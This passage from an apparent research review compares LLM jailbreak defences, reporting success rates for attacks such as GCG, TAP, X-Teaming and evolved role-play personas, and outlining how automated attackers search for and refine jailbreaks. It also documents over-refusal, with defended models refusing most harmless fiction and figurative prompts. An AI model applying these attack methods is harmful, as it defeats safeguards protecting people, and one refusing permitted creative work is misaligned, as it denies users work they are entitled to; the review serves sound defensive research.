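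The method also made Qwen 2.5 7B refuse fewer harmless requests. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 15.1% to 8.2%. This is probably because the training data included 2,500 harmless prompts, which the researchers appear to have disguised with the same techniques as the harmful ones. A model trained this way can't treat the disguise alone as proof of harm. The defence made each word only 12% to 18% slower to generate, but this figure excludes the time the model spends writing its reasoning, which could make the user wait much longer.

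### Thirteen guardrail settings against nine attacks

In an earlier review also abbreviated *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared guardrails that other groups had built. They tested 13 settings on Llama 3 8B and on Vicuna 13B, a model with much weaker safety training. The table shows the attack success rate on Vicuna for three of the settings. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta. GuardReasoner is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It can read either the prompt alone or the prompt and the answer.

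| Attack | No guardrail | Prompt Guard | GuardReasoner, prompt | GuardReasoner, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from real users | 47.4% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| GCG | 89.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| AutoDAN | 66.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| TAP | 53.0% | 57.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer (varied templates) | 82.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 48.0% |
| DrAttack (split requests) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 15.0% | 4.0% |
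| MultiJail (requests in Bengali) | 25.4% | 25.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| ActorAttack (fixed conversations) | 23.8% | 23.5% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| X-Teaming (adaptive conversations) | 96.0% | 98.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% |

Prompt Guard stopped every jailbreak from real users and nearly all of LLM-Fuzzer's, which are variations on templates written by people. But it did nothing against TAP, which has a language model write a new prompt for each request. It probably recognises the style of well-known jailbreaks and little else. GuardReasoner worked against a much wider range of attacks, which suggests that reasoning about a prompt helps a defence handle varied attacks. When GuardReasoner also read the answer, it did better against split requests but much worse against LLM-Fuzzer, so a developer might want to use both versions.

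Almost nothing worked against X-Teaming. Xu and colleagues measure a defence by the proportion of successful attacks that it eliminates:

(a − d) / a

where a is the attack success rate without the defence and d is the rate with it. Over the other eight attacks, GuardReasoner's prompt check reduced the average success rate from 58% to 6%, which gives a score of about 0.90. Against X-Teaming, its score was (0.96 − 0.94)/0.96, or about 0.02. The best result against X-Teaming on either model came from GradientCuff, a detector that uses the model's gradients. Even so, the attack succeeded 64% of the time on Llama 3, and GradientCuff lost most of this advantage on Vicuna.

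Guardrails that protected better usually used more memory, ran more slowly or raised more false alarms. GuardReasoner used the most memory and was among the slowest, and its prompt check had one of the higher false alarm rates. One version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to look for harmful parts of a prompt, flagged 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts. WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it read only the prompt, but less than 5% when it also read the answer, probably because a suspicious question often gets an obviously harmless answer.

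Wang and colleagues also rank the guardrails by a score that weights five measures equally: attack success, the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, delay, memory use and false alarms. Prompt Guard ranks first, although on average about 60% of the attacks got past it. For a developer worried about new attacks, the results for each attack type are more useful than the ranking.

This comparison measures the range of attacks a guardrail detects, but it doesn't separate attacks the guardrail trained on from those it didn't. Some of the guardrails may have trained on public jailbreaks much like those in the test. Prompt Guard's perfect result on users' jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that it would detect new methods. Its failure against TAP shows a gap in its coverage, whether or not it trained on similar attacks.

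### Whose refusals are they?

A guardrail can appear to stop attacks that the model behind it refused, as in Shen and colleagues' arena. With Llama 3, Prompt Guard let through every Bengali request, but only 4.4% succeeded, the same rate as without any guardrail.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *0%, 45%, or 99%* by counting a guardrail's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. They placed WildGuard in front of two open models and sent harmful requests disguised by encoding. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 prompts and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for less than half of the prompts stopped. When they instead gave WildGuard the plain request behind each disguised prompt, it blocked 98 of 100.

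A test can accidentally give a guardrail that plain request, which no guardrail would see in real use. The evaluation software these researchers examined has only one field for the prompt, so it can't separate the attacker's message from the benchmark's original request. A researcher who made this mistake could conclude that a guardrail generalises to an encoding it can't read.

### How much weight can these results bear?

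Results from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same model and attack. Pu and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded against the undefended Llama 3.1 8B on 16.8% of JailbreakBench requests. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that the same model answered 89% of PAIR's attacks on that benchmark, with a mean score of 0.705. Differences in how they ran PAIR and how they judged the answers may both contribute to the gap. Pu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o rated the answer 5 out of 5 for harm, so a partly useful answer counted as a failure. Their low success rates may therefore exclude some answers that CHASE's scoring would have counted.

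All of these results come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model might be better at working out the purpose of an unfamiliar prompt, but it would also understand more kinds of disguise, so it isn't clear whether attacks would succeed more or less often. PAIR, TAP and X-Teaming adapted to the responses they received, but nobody designed an attack specifically for CHASE's defender or for the model that reasons about disguises. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences are a good reason to expect that such an attack would have a higher success rate.

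Training on varied attacks still looks clearly better than training on one method, since the gap between 51% and 9% on methods new to both of CHASE's models is too large to be explained by small test sets. The shared-components hypothesis is a plausible explanation for the gap, and it also fits the results on disguised prompts, where protection spread furthest between methods with similar underlying ideas. If the hypothesis is correct, defences should offer little protection against a strategy whose components are missing from the training data, but neither study tested a strategy that clearly met that condition.

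## Do defences stop role-play strategies they were not trained on?

Defences trained against personas can stop new personas presented in a similar form. The few tests that used a different form of role-play gave less convincing results. None of the main studies left an entire role-play strategy out of training to test whether the defence would stop it.

Role-play is hard to cover with training examples because anyone can quickly invent a new character or plot, whereas a model can decode only a limited number of ciphers. The framing is also usually innocent, so a defence can't simply block it. Companies also want models that stay in character well, but this skill pulls a model towards what the character would say. Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, argue that sticking closely to a character's negative traits makes a model easier to jailbreak. *The Rise of Darkness*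 (2025) traces the risk to the combination of character and question. For example, a model playing a poisoner in a murder mystery can safely answer questions about the weather, but questions about doses are dangerous.

A model that recognises a role-play request as harmful may still comply with it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* cites work in which models did so even though they had noted the risk in their reasoning.

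### The gap in CHASE

In part of JailbreakBench's standard evaluation, no direct harmful request succeeded against CHASE's defender, and neither did any of the PAIR or GCG attacks written in advance for other models. But Markasserithodi and colleagues also tried hand-written role-play templates, and these succeeded 27.8% of the time, even though the defender's training attacks had included personas and fictional framings.

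The defender refused most of the harmless fictional prompts in XSTest, so a general tendency to comply with fiction does not explain why it failed to refuse some harmful ones. One possible reason is that the generator was told to write a single concise prompt, whereas the persona prompts that users share are often long and full of rules about how the character must answer. A defender trained only on short fictional framings might not generalise to a page of such rules.

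Markasserithodi and colleagues instead suggest that the results on these templates show the limit of what one cycle of training can achieve. They ran two more cycles but tested the resulting defenders only on the five automated methods, which leaves it unclear whether extra cycles would help against the templates. They also don't report the templates' success rate against the original model, so the training may have lowered it a lot or not at all.

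Fixed templates are not much of a threat in themselves, because a developer who has copies can add them to the training data. The 27.8% matters more as a sign of what might happen when a user writes a new persona. Markasserithodi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 90% of jailbreak prompts found in the wild used character role-play. That share may well be lower now, but weakness to new personas is still a large gap in a defence.

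### An attacker that starts from published strategies

One response is to give the attacker more strategies. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks. These included persuasion, code and two kinds of persona attack. The attacker, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, applied them to harmful requests from a pool of 4,000. The defender was RR, a model that other researchers had already hardened by changing its internal representations.

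Each round went like this:

1. The attacker received its failed attempts, analysed why they had failed, and wrote new strategies and prompts for the same requests.
2. Two judge models decided whether the defender's answers were unsafe.
3. The researchers repeated these steps up to five times, or until 95% of the requests had succeeded. They fine-tuned the attacker on its successes halfway through and again at the end.
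4. They trained the defender to refuse the successful attacks, and mixed in ordinary chat data to keep it helpful.

In each of the two rounds, the researchers trained the defender from the original RR model, because training the latest version further might have made it forget what it had learned earlier.

They then tested each version on 100 new requests, with eight attempts at each. After its first round of training, the attacker succeeded at least once on 73% of the requests, but on only 4% once the defender had trained too. A second round of attacker training raised this to 9%, and a second round of defender training lowered it to 7%. That last change amounts to two requests, so nearly all the measurable improvement came from the first round. The attacker did not train against the final defender.

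Fiction and role-play made up the largest category of successful strategies in the first round, but less than 5% of them in the second. Wang and colleagues describe the first-round share inconsistently, as a majority in a figure caption and as about 25% in the text.

This attacker succeeded much less often with fiction. Its overall success rate fell sharply as fiction's share shrank, so growth in other categories alone can't explain the smaller share. The attacker hadn't become weaker in general, since its success rate against LAT, another hardened model that wasn't used in the training, rose from 39% to 60%.

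However, the categories overlap. The fiction and role-play category included posing as a security consultant, which is a professional pretext. In the second round, about 22% of the successful attacks fell into a category that combined indirect questions with hypothetical scenarios. A hypothetical dilemma can be close to a short story, so the attacker may have moved from fiction to the nearest framing that the defender hadn't learned to refuse.

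The larger problem is that these shares cover only one attacker's successes, so we can't tell whether the defender had learned to handle fiction or the attacker was just bad at writing new kinds of it. A better test would use new personas written by people, but Wang and colleagues didn't run one. They did use JailbreakChat, a collection of jailbreaks written and shared by users, but these had succeeded only 0.5% of the time before the training, which left almost no room for improvement.

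They also tried five attack methods from outside the ten papers. Four of them already failed almost every time against the original RR model. The fifth, Simple Adaptive Attack, succeeded 100% of the time against that model, 96% after one round and 38% after two. These figures come from a rule-based judge, whereas a language-model judge had counted most of the attacks on the original model as failures. Even so, the 96% suggests that a defender can learn to block most of its own attacker's strategies while gaining very little protection against an unrelated one.

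### Making the decision independent of the persona

No training set can contain every persona, so Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, tried to make the persona irrelevant to the model's decision about safety. Their method is called persona-invariant alignment. For any harmful request q and any persona p, the goal is

P(safe response | p, q) ≈ P(safe response | q)

The persona may change the style of the response, but it shouldn't change how likely the response is to be safe. Most models already refuse plain harmful requests, so a model that met this condition would refuse them in any persona.

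The method first searches for personas that jailbreak the model. The search starts with 35 character descriptions and runs for 40 generations. In each generation, a language model merges some descriptions and rewrites others, and the system tests the new personas on harmful requests. Some of the requests change each generation, so that a persona can't succeed by working on only a few.

An ordinary evolutionary search scores each persona by its own results. This one also gives a persona credit for the success of personas derived from it, with less credit for more distant descendants, and it favours rarely used personas to avoid reusing the same few. Li and colleagues found that this produced stronger personas in fewer generations. On one set of harmful requests, attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded 1.6% of the time without a persona and 93.6% with the evolved personas. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate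 rose from 1.0% to 63.9%.

For training, the researchers chose 100 short, varied personas that had each succeeded at least 60% of the time. They then trained the model to reduce a combination of three losses:

L = L_DPO + 0.1 × L_SFT + L_PIC

L_DPO is the loss from direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. L_SFT is the loss from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. For a third of this fine-tuning data, another model rewrote the response in a random persona so that the defender wouldn't learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm.

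L_PIC is the part that makes the decision independent of the persona:

L_PIC = the average of KL( π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q) )

Here π(· | q) is the model's probability distribution over responses to the plain request, and π(· | p, q) is its distribution when the persona is present. KL divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and is zero when they are identical. To simplify, suppose the model can only refuse or comply. If it refuses the plain request 98% of the time but refuses only 30% of the time with a persona, the divergence is

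0.98 × ln(0.98/0.30) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.70) ≈ 1.09

If training raises the refusal rate with the persona to 95%, the divergence drops to about 0.01.

This loss trains the model's response under a persona to match its response to the plain request, but not the reverse. If it worked in both directions, the model could also make the two match by becoming unsafe without a persona. This is similar to on-policy consistency training, but Li and colleagues also search for difficult personas and use explicit examples of safe and unsafe responses.

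Li and colleagues justify the loss with a theorem that limits how much the response can depend on the persona. But the theorem uses the KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order. They switched the order in the loss because the theorem's order can push a model towards a single stock response. That is a sensible practical choice, but it means a low training loss doesn't guarantee the limit in the theorem.

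### How well did it work on new personas?

For the main test, Li and colleagues built new personas from personality types and evolved them with an older search method and on a different model, Qwen3-Max. The table shows attack success rates before training, after training without the consistency loss L_PIC, and after the full training. The first row is an average over seven sets of requests, including DAN.

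| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: no L_PIC | Qwen: full | Llama: before | Llama: no L_PIC | Llama: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New personas, average | 60.1% | 9.9% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| New personas added to DAN prompts | 47.5% | 18.3% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% | 13.3% |
| DAN prompts alone | 32.9% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| WildJailbreak, no added persona | 45.8% | 27.3% | 24.2% | 12.5% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

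The first row is good evidence that training on 100 personas protects against others. Li and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam, which trains its defenders through self-play on other kinds of jailbreak. Attacks using the new personas still succeeded 34.0% of the time against its Qwen defender and 20.7% against its Llama defender. Training on other kinds of jailbreak therefore doesn't seem to replace training on personas.

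Most of the improvement came without the consistency loss, L_PIC, and was probably due to the persona examples themselves. Preference training and fine-tuning alone brought the average down to 9.9% for Qwen and 7.2% for Llama. Adding L_PIC was still useful, cutting those averages by nearly half for Qwen and over a quarter for Llama.

The prompts with new personas also all used the same layout as the training prompts, with the persona in one place and the question in another. The question was always in plain words, so a model could do well by learning to find it and ignore everything else. This wouldn't help much with a story in which the harmful request is a line of dialogue, or in which the plot only implies it.

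The last two rows are closer to a test of unfamiliar role-play. Real users wrote the DAN prompts without this layout, and WildJailbreak combines many tactics. Both sets succeeded much less often after training, especially against Llama. But about a seventh of the DAN prompts and a quarter of the WildJailbreak prompts still worked against Qwen, far more than the 5.4% average for new personas. The consistency loss made only a small difference to Qwen on these prompts, although it roughly halved the remaining success rates for Llama.

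The same judge, WildGuard, selected the successful personas during the search and scored the final tests, so any kind of harmful answer it missed during the search would also go uncounted in the tests.

The training had little effect on ordinary role-play. On CharacterEval, a Chinese test of role-playing conversation, the average scores for character consistency, conversation and appeal started between about 2.7 and 3.6 and fell by at most 0.06. However, Li and colleagues don't report how the trained model responds to a harmless question paired with one of the sinister personas from their search.

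### Role-playing agents that have to stay in character

In products built to play characters, the company chooses the persona, so the model can't treat it as suspicious, and a standard refusal message would spoil the experience. The company may also access the model only through another company's service, in which case it can't change the model's weights.

Liao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Baidu, designed a defence for this situation called DASE. It has two cycles, and neither involves retraining a model:

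- **The attacker cycle** writes questions that exploit a particular character's traits and background. When the defender resists one, the system analyses the failed attack and revises the attacker's notes on what to try next.
- **The defender cycle** answers these questions along with ordinary ones. When an answer is unsafe or out of character, the system revises the defender's notes, rewrites the answer, and saves the new version if it passes both checks.

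The defender's notes contain general safety rules, rules for each character, and examples of good answers. For each new question, the system retrieves the relevant notes and adds them to the prompt.

DASE aims to maximise a product of two scores:

utility = safety × consistency with the character

A flat refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for consistency has a utility of 0.2. A refusal in the character's own voice that scores 0.9 on both has a utility of 0.81. An answer that plays a villain perfectly but gives dangerous instructions scores 0 for safety, so its utility is 0. This scoring encourages refusals that stay in character, which ordinary refusal training tends to neglect.

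In one example, a user asks two characters for an undetectable poison. D'Artagnan, the musketeer, calls poison a coward's weapon. Freddy Krueger, the killer from the horror films, mocks the user for wanting something so dull and recommends claws instead. Liao and colleagues count this as safe, which seems reasonable because it contains no usable instructions, but a judge that checked only for violent language might label it unsafe.

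DASE raised the average refusal rate for jailbreaks from 62.5% to 78.3% on Kimi K2, a large open model, and from 79.6% to 84.0% on GPT-5.2. Without DASE's attacker, Kimi K2 reached only 66.1%. But both attack methods behind these averages disguise the request, one with ciphers and the other with code. Liao and colleagues list the AIM persona among their tests but give no result for it. They also say that DASE generalises to unseen personas, but don't report results for those personas separately.

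The closest result to role-play comes from DASE's own attacker. When the attacker had completed 1,000 rounds, the base model refused 62% of its questions, and a defender with notes from 1,000 rounds refused 76%. Defenders with more rounds of practice did better against every version of the attacker. But they built their notes by practising against this kind of attacker, so the 76% doesn't show how they would do against a person with a different approach.

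Role-playing scores also rose. On RoleBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions in a role and what it knows about the character, Kimi K2 went from 24.6 to 35.4 and GPT-5.2 from 23.4 to 35.6. Nearly all of Kimi K2's gain disappeared when the researchers removed the example answers, so the examples seem to matter much more than the rules here. RoleBench doesn't measure whether refusals stay in character, and the only evidence that they do is a few printed examples.

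Notes written for one model also helped another, but they helped less against jailbreaks than notes written for that model. Kimi K2 refused 70.2% of jailbreaks with GPT-5.2's notes and 78.3% with its own. A company that switched models could therefore keep its notes, but would probably need to run the two cycles again.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes another defence that stores rules outside the model. In one case, a request hidden inside several layers of fiction gets a harmful answer, and the system then writes a rule for refusing similar requests. The rule might work well the second time, but the defence learns the strategy only by failing against it. Because the rule is to refuse detailed instructions in this kind of role-play, it could also block harmless stories with the same structure.

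Other researchers change the model that plays the character. *The Rise of Darkness* proposes adjusting the balance between safety and faithful acting according to the combined risk of the character and the question, which would let the model play a villain faithfully most of the time. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes training a broadly kind, honest and capable character into the model. That could help if personas work partly by moving a model away from its default assistant character, as Lu and colleagues found, but a user can still ask such a model to play somebody else.

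### Three aims compared

A defence can cover more personas, make the model respond the same way whatever the persona, or judge the model's output. These approaches fail in different cases, and for unfamiliar role-play those differences matter more than average success rates.

Covering more personas is the easiest approach because a generator can keep producing them. It also doesn't depend on assumptions about where the persona ends and the request begins, so it can include long stories and conversations. But protection seems to extend mainly to role-play that resembles the training examples. The clearest evidence is CHASE's 27.8%. Wang and colleagues' results are inconclusive on this point because their attacker tested only fiction it had generated.

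Making a model's response independent of the persona is the defence with the best evidence on new characters, which comes from Li and colleagues' main test. The method needs a plain version of each request to learn from, and it works best when the request would be harmful in any setting. For many requests, the harm depends on the context. A question about how a burglar chooses a house could come from a crime writer, a worried homeowner or a burglar, and a good answer might depend on which. If a developer applied the same training to borderline requests, the model would learn to ignore context it should use.

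Judging the content doesn't require the developer to anticipate the story. It is also the only one of the three aims that many people have tested while free to invent their own role-play, which they did in Anthropic's bounty programmes. Few of them got past the detectors, although outside experts later broke one version.

But those detectors covered a narrow set of dangers, and the programmes didn't report results for role-play separately. Detecting many kinds of harm is harder, and GuardReasoner barely reduced X-Teaming's success rate even when it read the answers too. Harm is also hard to detect when it comes from the relationship between the user and the character. For example, a companion character that slowly encourages someone to hurt themselves may never produce a sentence that looks dangerous on its own.

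A developer could combine persona-invariant training with a detector that reads the model's answers. The training would stop many simple persona attacks early, and the detector might catch a harmful answer when the request was hidden in a story. None of these studies tested that combination on role-play that people wrote specifically to defeat it.

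## What do these defences cost users who want fiction or role-play?

Training a model to treat unfamiliar stories as possible attacks can also make it refuse harmless requests for fiction or role-play. For example, it might refuse to help a novelist write a convincing poisoner, or to play a tyrant for a history teacher's pupils to question. How often this happens depends heavily on the harmless examples in the defence's training data.

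### Why a model learns to refuse stories

A model in training tends to pick up whichever rule is easiest to learn. Suppose a developer trains on 800 attacks that nearly all use a story or a persona, and on 800 harmless requests that are all plain instructions. The rule "refuse anything with a story in it" gets almost every example right. So does "refuse if a full answer would be dangerous", but that rule is much harder to learn because the model has to work out what the user is really requesting in each story. Nothing in this data favours the harder rule, but if 400 of the harmless requests were also stories, the easy rule would get those 400 wrong.

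Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this idea on plain requests. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request about opening the cabinet legally. An uncensored Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before safety fine-tuning and 71.4% afterwards, even though harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training. When the researchers reworded the harmless requests to resemble the training data less, the refusal rate dropped to 45.4%.

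*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models may reject harmless queries even when the safety labels are correct. The wording of the refusals may also contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each refusal in the training data into a refusal statement and an explanation, and finds that the statement is a significant cause of false refusals. If the same stock sentence follows every suspicious prompt, it is probably easy for a model to link that sentence to how the prompt looks.

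### What CHASE's defender refused

CHASE is the clearest example of this problem. Its defender complied with only 44.4% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. The paper's abstract reports a false refusal rate of 0%, but that figure comes from 100 new prompts from Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions that also supplied the defender's harmless training data. Markasserithodi and colleagues break the XSTest result down by prompt type.

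| Type of harmless prompt | Prompts | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 25 | 96% |
| Definitions | 25 | 76% |
| Historical events | 25 | 68% |
| Words with a second, dangerous meaning | 25 | 44% |
| Discrimination questions that make no sense | 50 | 42% |
| Violent verbs applied to harmless targets | 25 | 28% |
| Figurative language | 25 | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 25 | 16% |
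| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 25 | 8% |

Most categories have only 25 prompts, so these percentages are rough. The 8% is two prompts, and the true rate could be as high as about 26%. The paper also gives no XSTest result for the original model. But Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, refused only around 5% of these prompts before co-training, so most of the refusals probably come from CHASE's training.

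Markasserithodi and colleagues describe the refusals as concentrated on fiction and role-play, but the table only partly supports this. The defender also refused prompts with figurative language or with violent verbs and harmless targets, neither of which is fiction, and more than half of the prompts containing words with a second meaning. It seems to have become more likely to refuse dangerous-looking words in general, an effect that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates with a question about how to kill a Python process. Adding harmless stories to the training data would therefore fix only part of the problem.

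The model also became worse at questions it did answer. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in maths, science and the humanities. Coding and information extraction were much less affected. The researchers caution that the defender is less suitable for tasks that need mathematical or creative ability.

A false refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless prompts it covers. Suppose a model refuses 92% of harmless prompts set in games or fiction and none of the others. If games and fiction account for 2% of the harmless prompts a general assistant receives, its false refusal rate is about 2%. In a story-writing app where they account for 80%, the same model's rate is about 74%.

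### Is refusing fiction worth the price?

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing pretend scenarios is justified. They cite research in which 98% of jailbreak prompts found in the wild involved some kind of pretending, so a defender that refuses such scenarios blocks the method most attackers use. They also quote a suggestion from the XSTest paper that it may be worth refusing unsafe requests in fictional settings to get rid of simple jailbreaks.

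That suggestion concerns requests for *unsafe* responses. The XSTest prompts in the table were harmless, so the quotation doesn't support refusing them.

The 98% figure is the share of jailbreaks that involve pretending. A developer deciding whether to refuse fiction needs to know the share of fictional prompts that are jailbreaks. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and 98% of jailbreaks and 5% of harmless prompts use fiction. A million prompts would then contain 980 fictional jailbreaks and 49,950 harmless fictional prompts, so about 98% of the requests for fiction would be harmless.

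Refusing stories also hurts honest users more than attackers, because an attacker can switch to a professional pretext, while a novelist wants the story itself. And CHASE's defender didn't reliably stop attackers from using fiction, since hand-written role-play templates still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

For some products, it makes sense to accept more refusals of harmless fiction in exchange for better protection against attacks. A bank's customer service assistant doesn't need to write thrillers, so little is lost if it refuses. A developer might also accept many false refusals on subjects like nerve agents, where one detailed answer could contribute to many deaths. But CHASE's defender treated harmless fiction in general as suspicious, which seems like a bad trade for a general-purpose model.

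### False refusals in current models

Commercial models do far better than CHASE's defender on XSTest, but they still make mistakes on harder tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent harmless prompts from several public collections to six models in August 2026. The table shows how often each model wrote a refusal.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard prompts | FalseReject |
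|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Haiku 4.5 refuses almost none of the harmless prompts in one collection but nearly half of those in another. Language models wrote and checked the OR-Bench prompts, so some may be less harmless than labelled, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

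The table leaves out prompts that a separate classifier blocked. For Opus 5, the classifier blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Across all of Jordan's prompts, including some harmful ones, it accounted for about half of Opus 5's refusals. Users may not notice which component refused, but developers need to know, because retraining the model doesn't reduce the classifier's false alarms.

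None of these collections mainly tests fiction. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds that XSTest and OR-Bench consist mostly of single prompts, so they miss refusals that depend on a longer conversation, as refusals in role-play often do.

The best recent evidence on creative work comes from *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026), which gave models several dozen tasks in designing interactive stories. Safety filters blocked four tasks (two puzzles, a rule system and a plot outline) for Claude Fable 5 as "violative cyber content". OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Some refusals across the benchmark went away on a second attempt, and others only after the researchers said the content was fictitious. The cyber blocks show that even a filter for one narrow danger can interfere with fiction.

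Some models also held back when answering meant making things up. One wouldn't explain a character's childhood fear of bananas, for example. Koenitz and colleagues solved this by telling the models to act as narrative designers. A developer who counted such answers as safety refusals would try to fix the wrong problem.

Talking about existing fiction seems to be much less of a problem. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports that six frontier models declined in only 0.07% of cases to discuss books that people had tried to ban. The models added warnings 8 to 15 percentage points more often for these books than for others. A reader can ignore a warning, but one in the middle of a scene would still spoil it.

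Older studies found worse problems. Comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) complained that filters kept them from writing about common subjects in comedy, and one said a model took his dark humour as a sign he was suicidal. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco and Röttger (2025) asked models to adopt personas from different social groups and judge whether texts were offensive. Under the loosest instructions, Llama 2 13B refused 74.3% of the time. False refusals depended heavily on the model, so this rate is weak evidence about current models.

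Refusal counts also don't measure how well a model plays a role when it does comply. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training makes models play villains less convincingly. *The Rise of Darkness* found that training on more villain dialogue improved the acting but lowered safety scores.

### Adding harmless stories to the training data

The most direct remedy is to train on harmless prompts that look like the attacks, as in the WildTeaming experiments.

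Xue and colleagues show that this may take few examples. They created 248 by pairing the harmless versions of their training requests with helpful answers, and compared these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
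| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples worked much better, but the comparison probably exaggerates their advantage. A model that refuses 95.8% of school maths problems has a more basic fault than reacting to cues from harmful requests. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which can be inaccurate. In Jordan's tests, a similar search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two judge models put it at 20.9%.

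With reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, the matched examples reduced refusals of harmless JailbreakBench requests from 67% to 18%, but the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model answered rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

A developer could take each successful story attack, keep the characters and setting, and replace the dangerous request with a harmless one. CHASE's defender trained on about 800 rewrites, so this experiment would have needed few resources.

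Another remedy is to have the model think about a request before deciding whether to refuse it. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, fine-tuned 15 models to reflect on safety first, which significantly reduced false refusals without making the models less safe. This seems promising for stories, where the model has to judge the request separately from its setting, though users would wait longer for a reply.

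### Rules, rewards and judging the answer

Harmless examples are easier to write with a clear rule about what the model should allow. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use written lists of permitted and restricted content, and examples generated from the permitted list made the detectors considerably more robust. A similar rule for fiction might permit a poisoner's motives and the victim's symptoms but not a usable recipe for the poison. The existing evidence concerns chemistry, and borderline cases in fiction are probably harder to describe.

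The reward can also be designed to discourage refusals. CHASE's defender was trained only on harmful prompts during reinforcement learning, so refusing was always the better choice. *CODEL*, a defence against prompt injection by Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), instead rewards safety and progress on the user's task separately. It gives 2 points for resisting an attack and 1.2 for making progress on the task, and deducts 2.5 for wasting the step. An agent that resists an attack but wastes the step therefore ends up with −0.5, compared with 3.2 if it also makes progress on the task.

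The success rate of attacks fell from 36.4% to 4.2%, and the agent's score for completing tasks under attack was 0.831, compared with 0.602 for the best rival defence. OpenAI says that training on GPT-Red's attacks left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities unaffected. For fiction, though, a judge would have to score how well the model delivered the scene, which is much more subjective than scoring an agent's progress on a task.

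Judging the answer instead of the request avoids some of this difficulty. A model can write a scene in a poisoner's kitchen without giving a recipe, and a judge can then classify the scene as harmless. WildGuard raised fewer than half as many false alarms on OR-Bench when it read answers as well as prompts, but this result doesn't test fiction. A filter that checks the answer as the model writes it may cut off a scene halfway through, which some writers would find worse than a refusal at the start.

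### Why a flag should lead to a second check

Jailbreaks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it flags something. Suppose 100 of every million exchanges are jailbreaks, and a detector catches 95% of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are real is

95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

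If the system refused every flagged exchange immediately, about ten of every eleven refusals would be mistakes. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05%, about the share of production queries that Anthropic's latest system flagged, would raise the share of correct flags to only about 16% (95 of 595). The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the flags to be correct.

A second check can do much better because jailbreaks are far more common among flagged exchanges than among all exchanges. Suppose a larger model reviews the 1,095 flagged exchanges, confirms 95% of the real jailbreaks and clears 98% of the false alarms. The system then refuses about 90 jailbreaks and 20 harmless exchanges, so about 82% of its refusals are correct. It misses about 10 jailbreaks instead of 5, but wrongly refuses 20 exchanges instead of 1,000. The larger model reviews only about one exchange in 900, so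 it is practical for it to consider the whole conversation and the answer.

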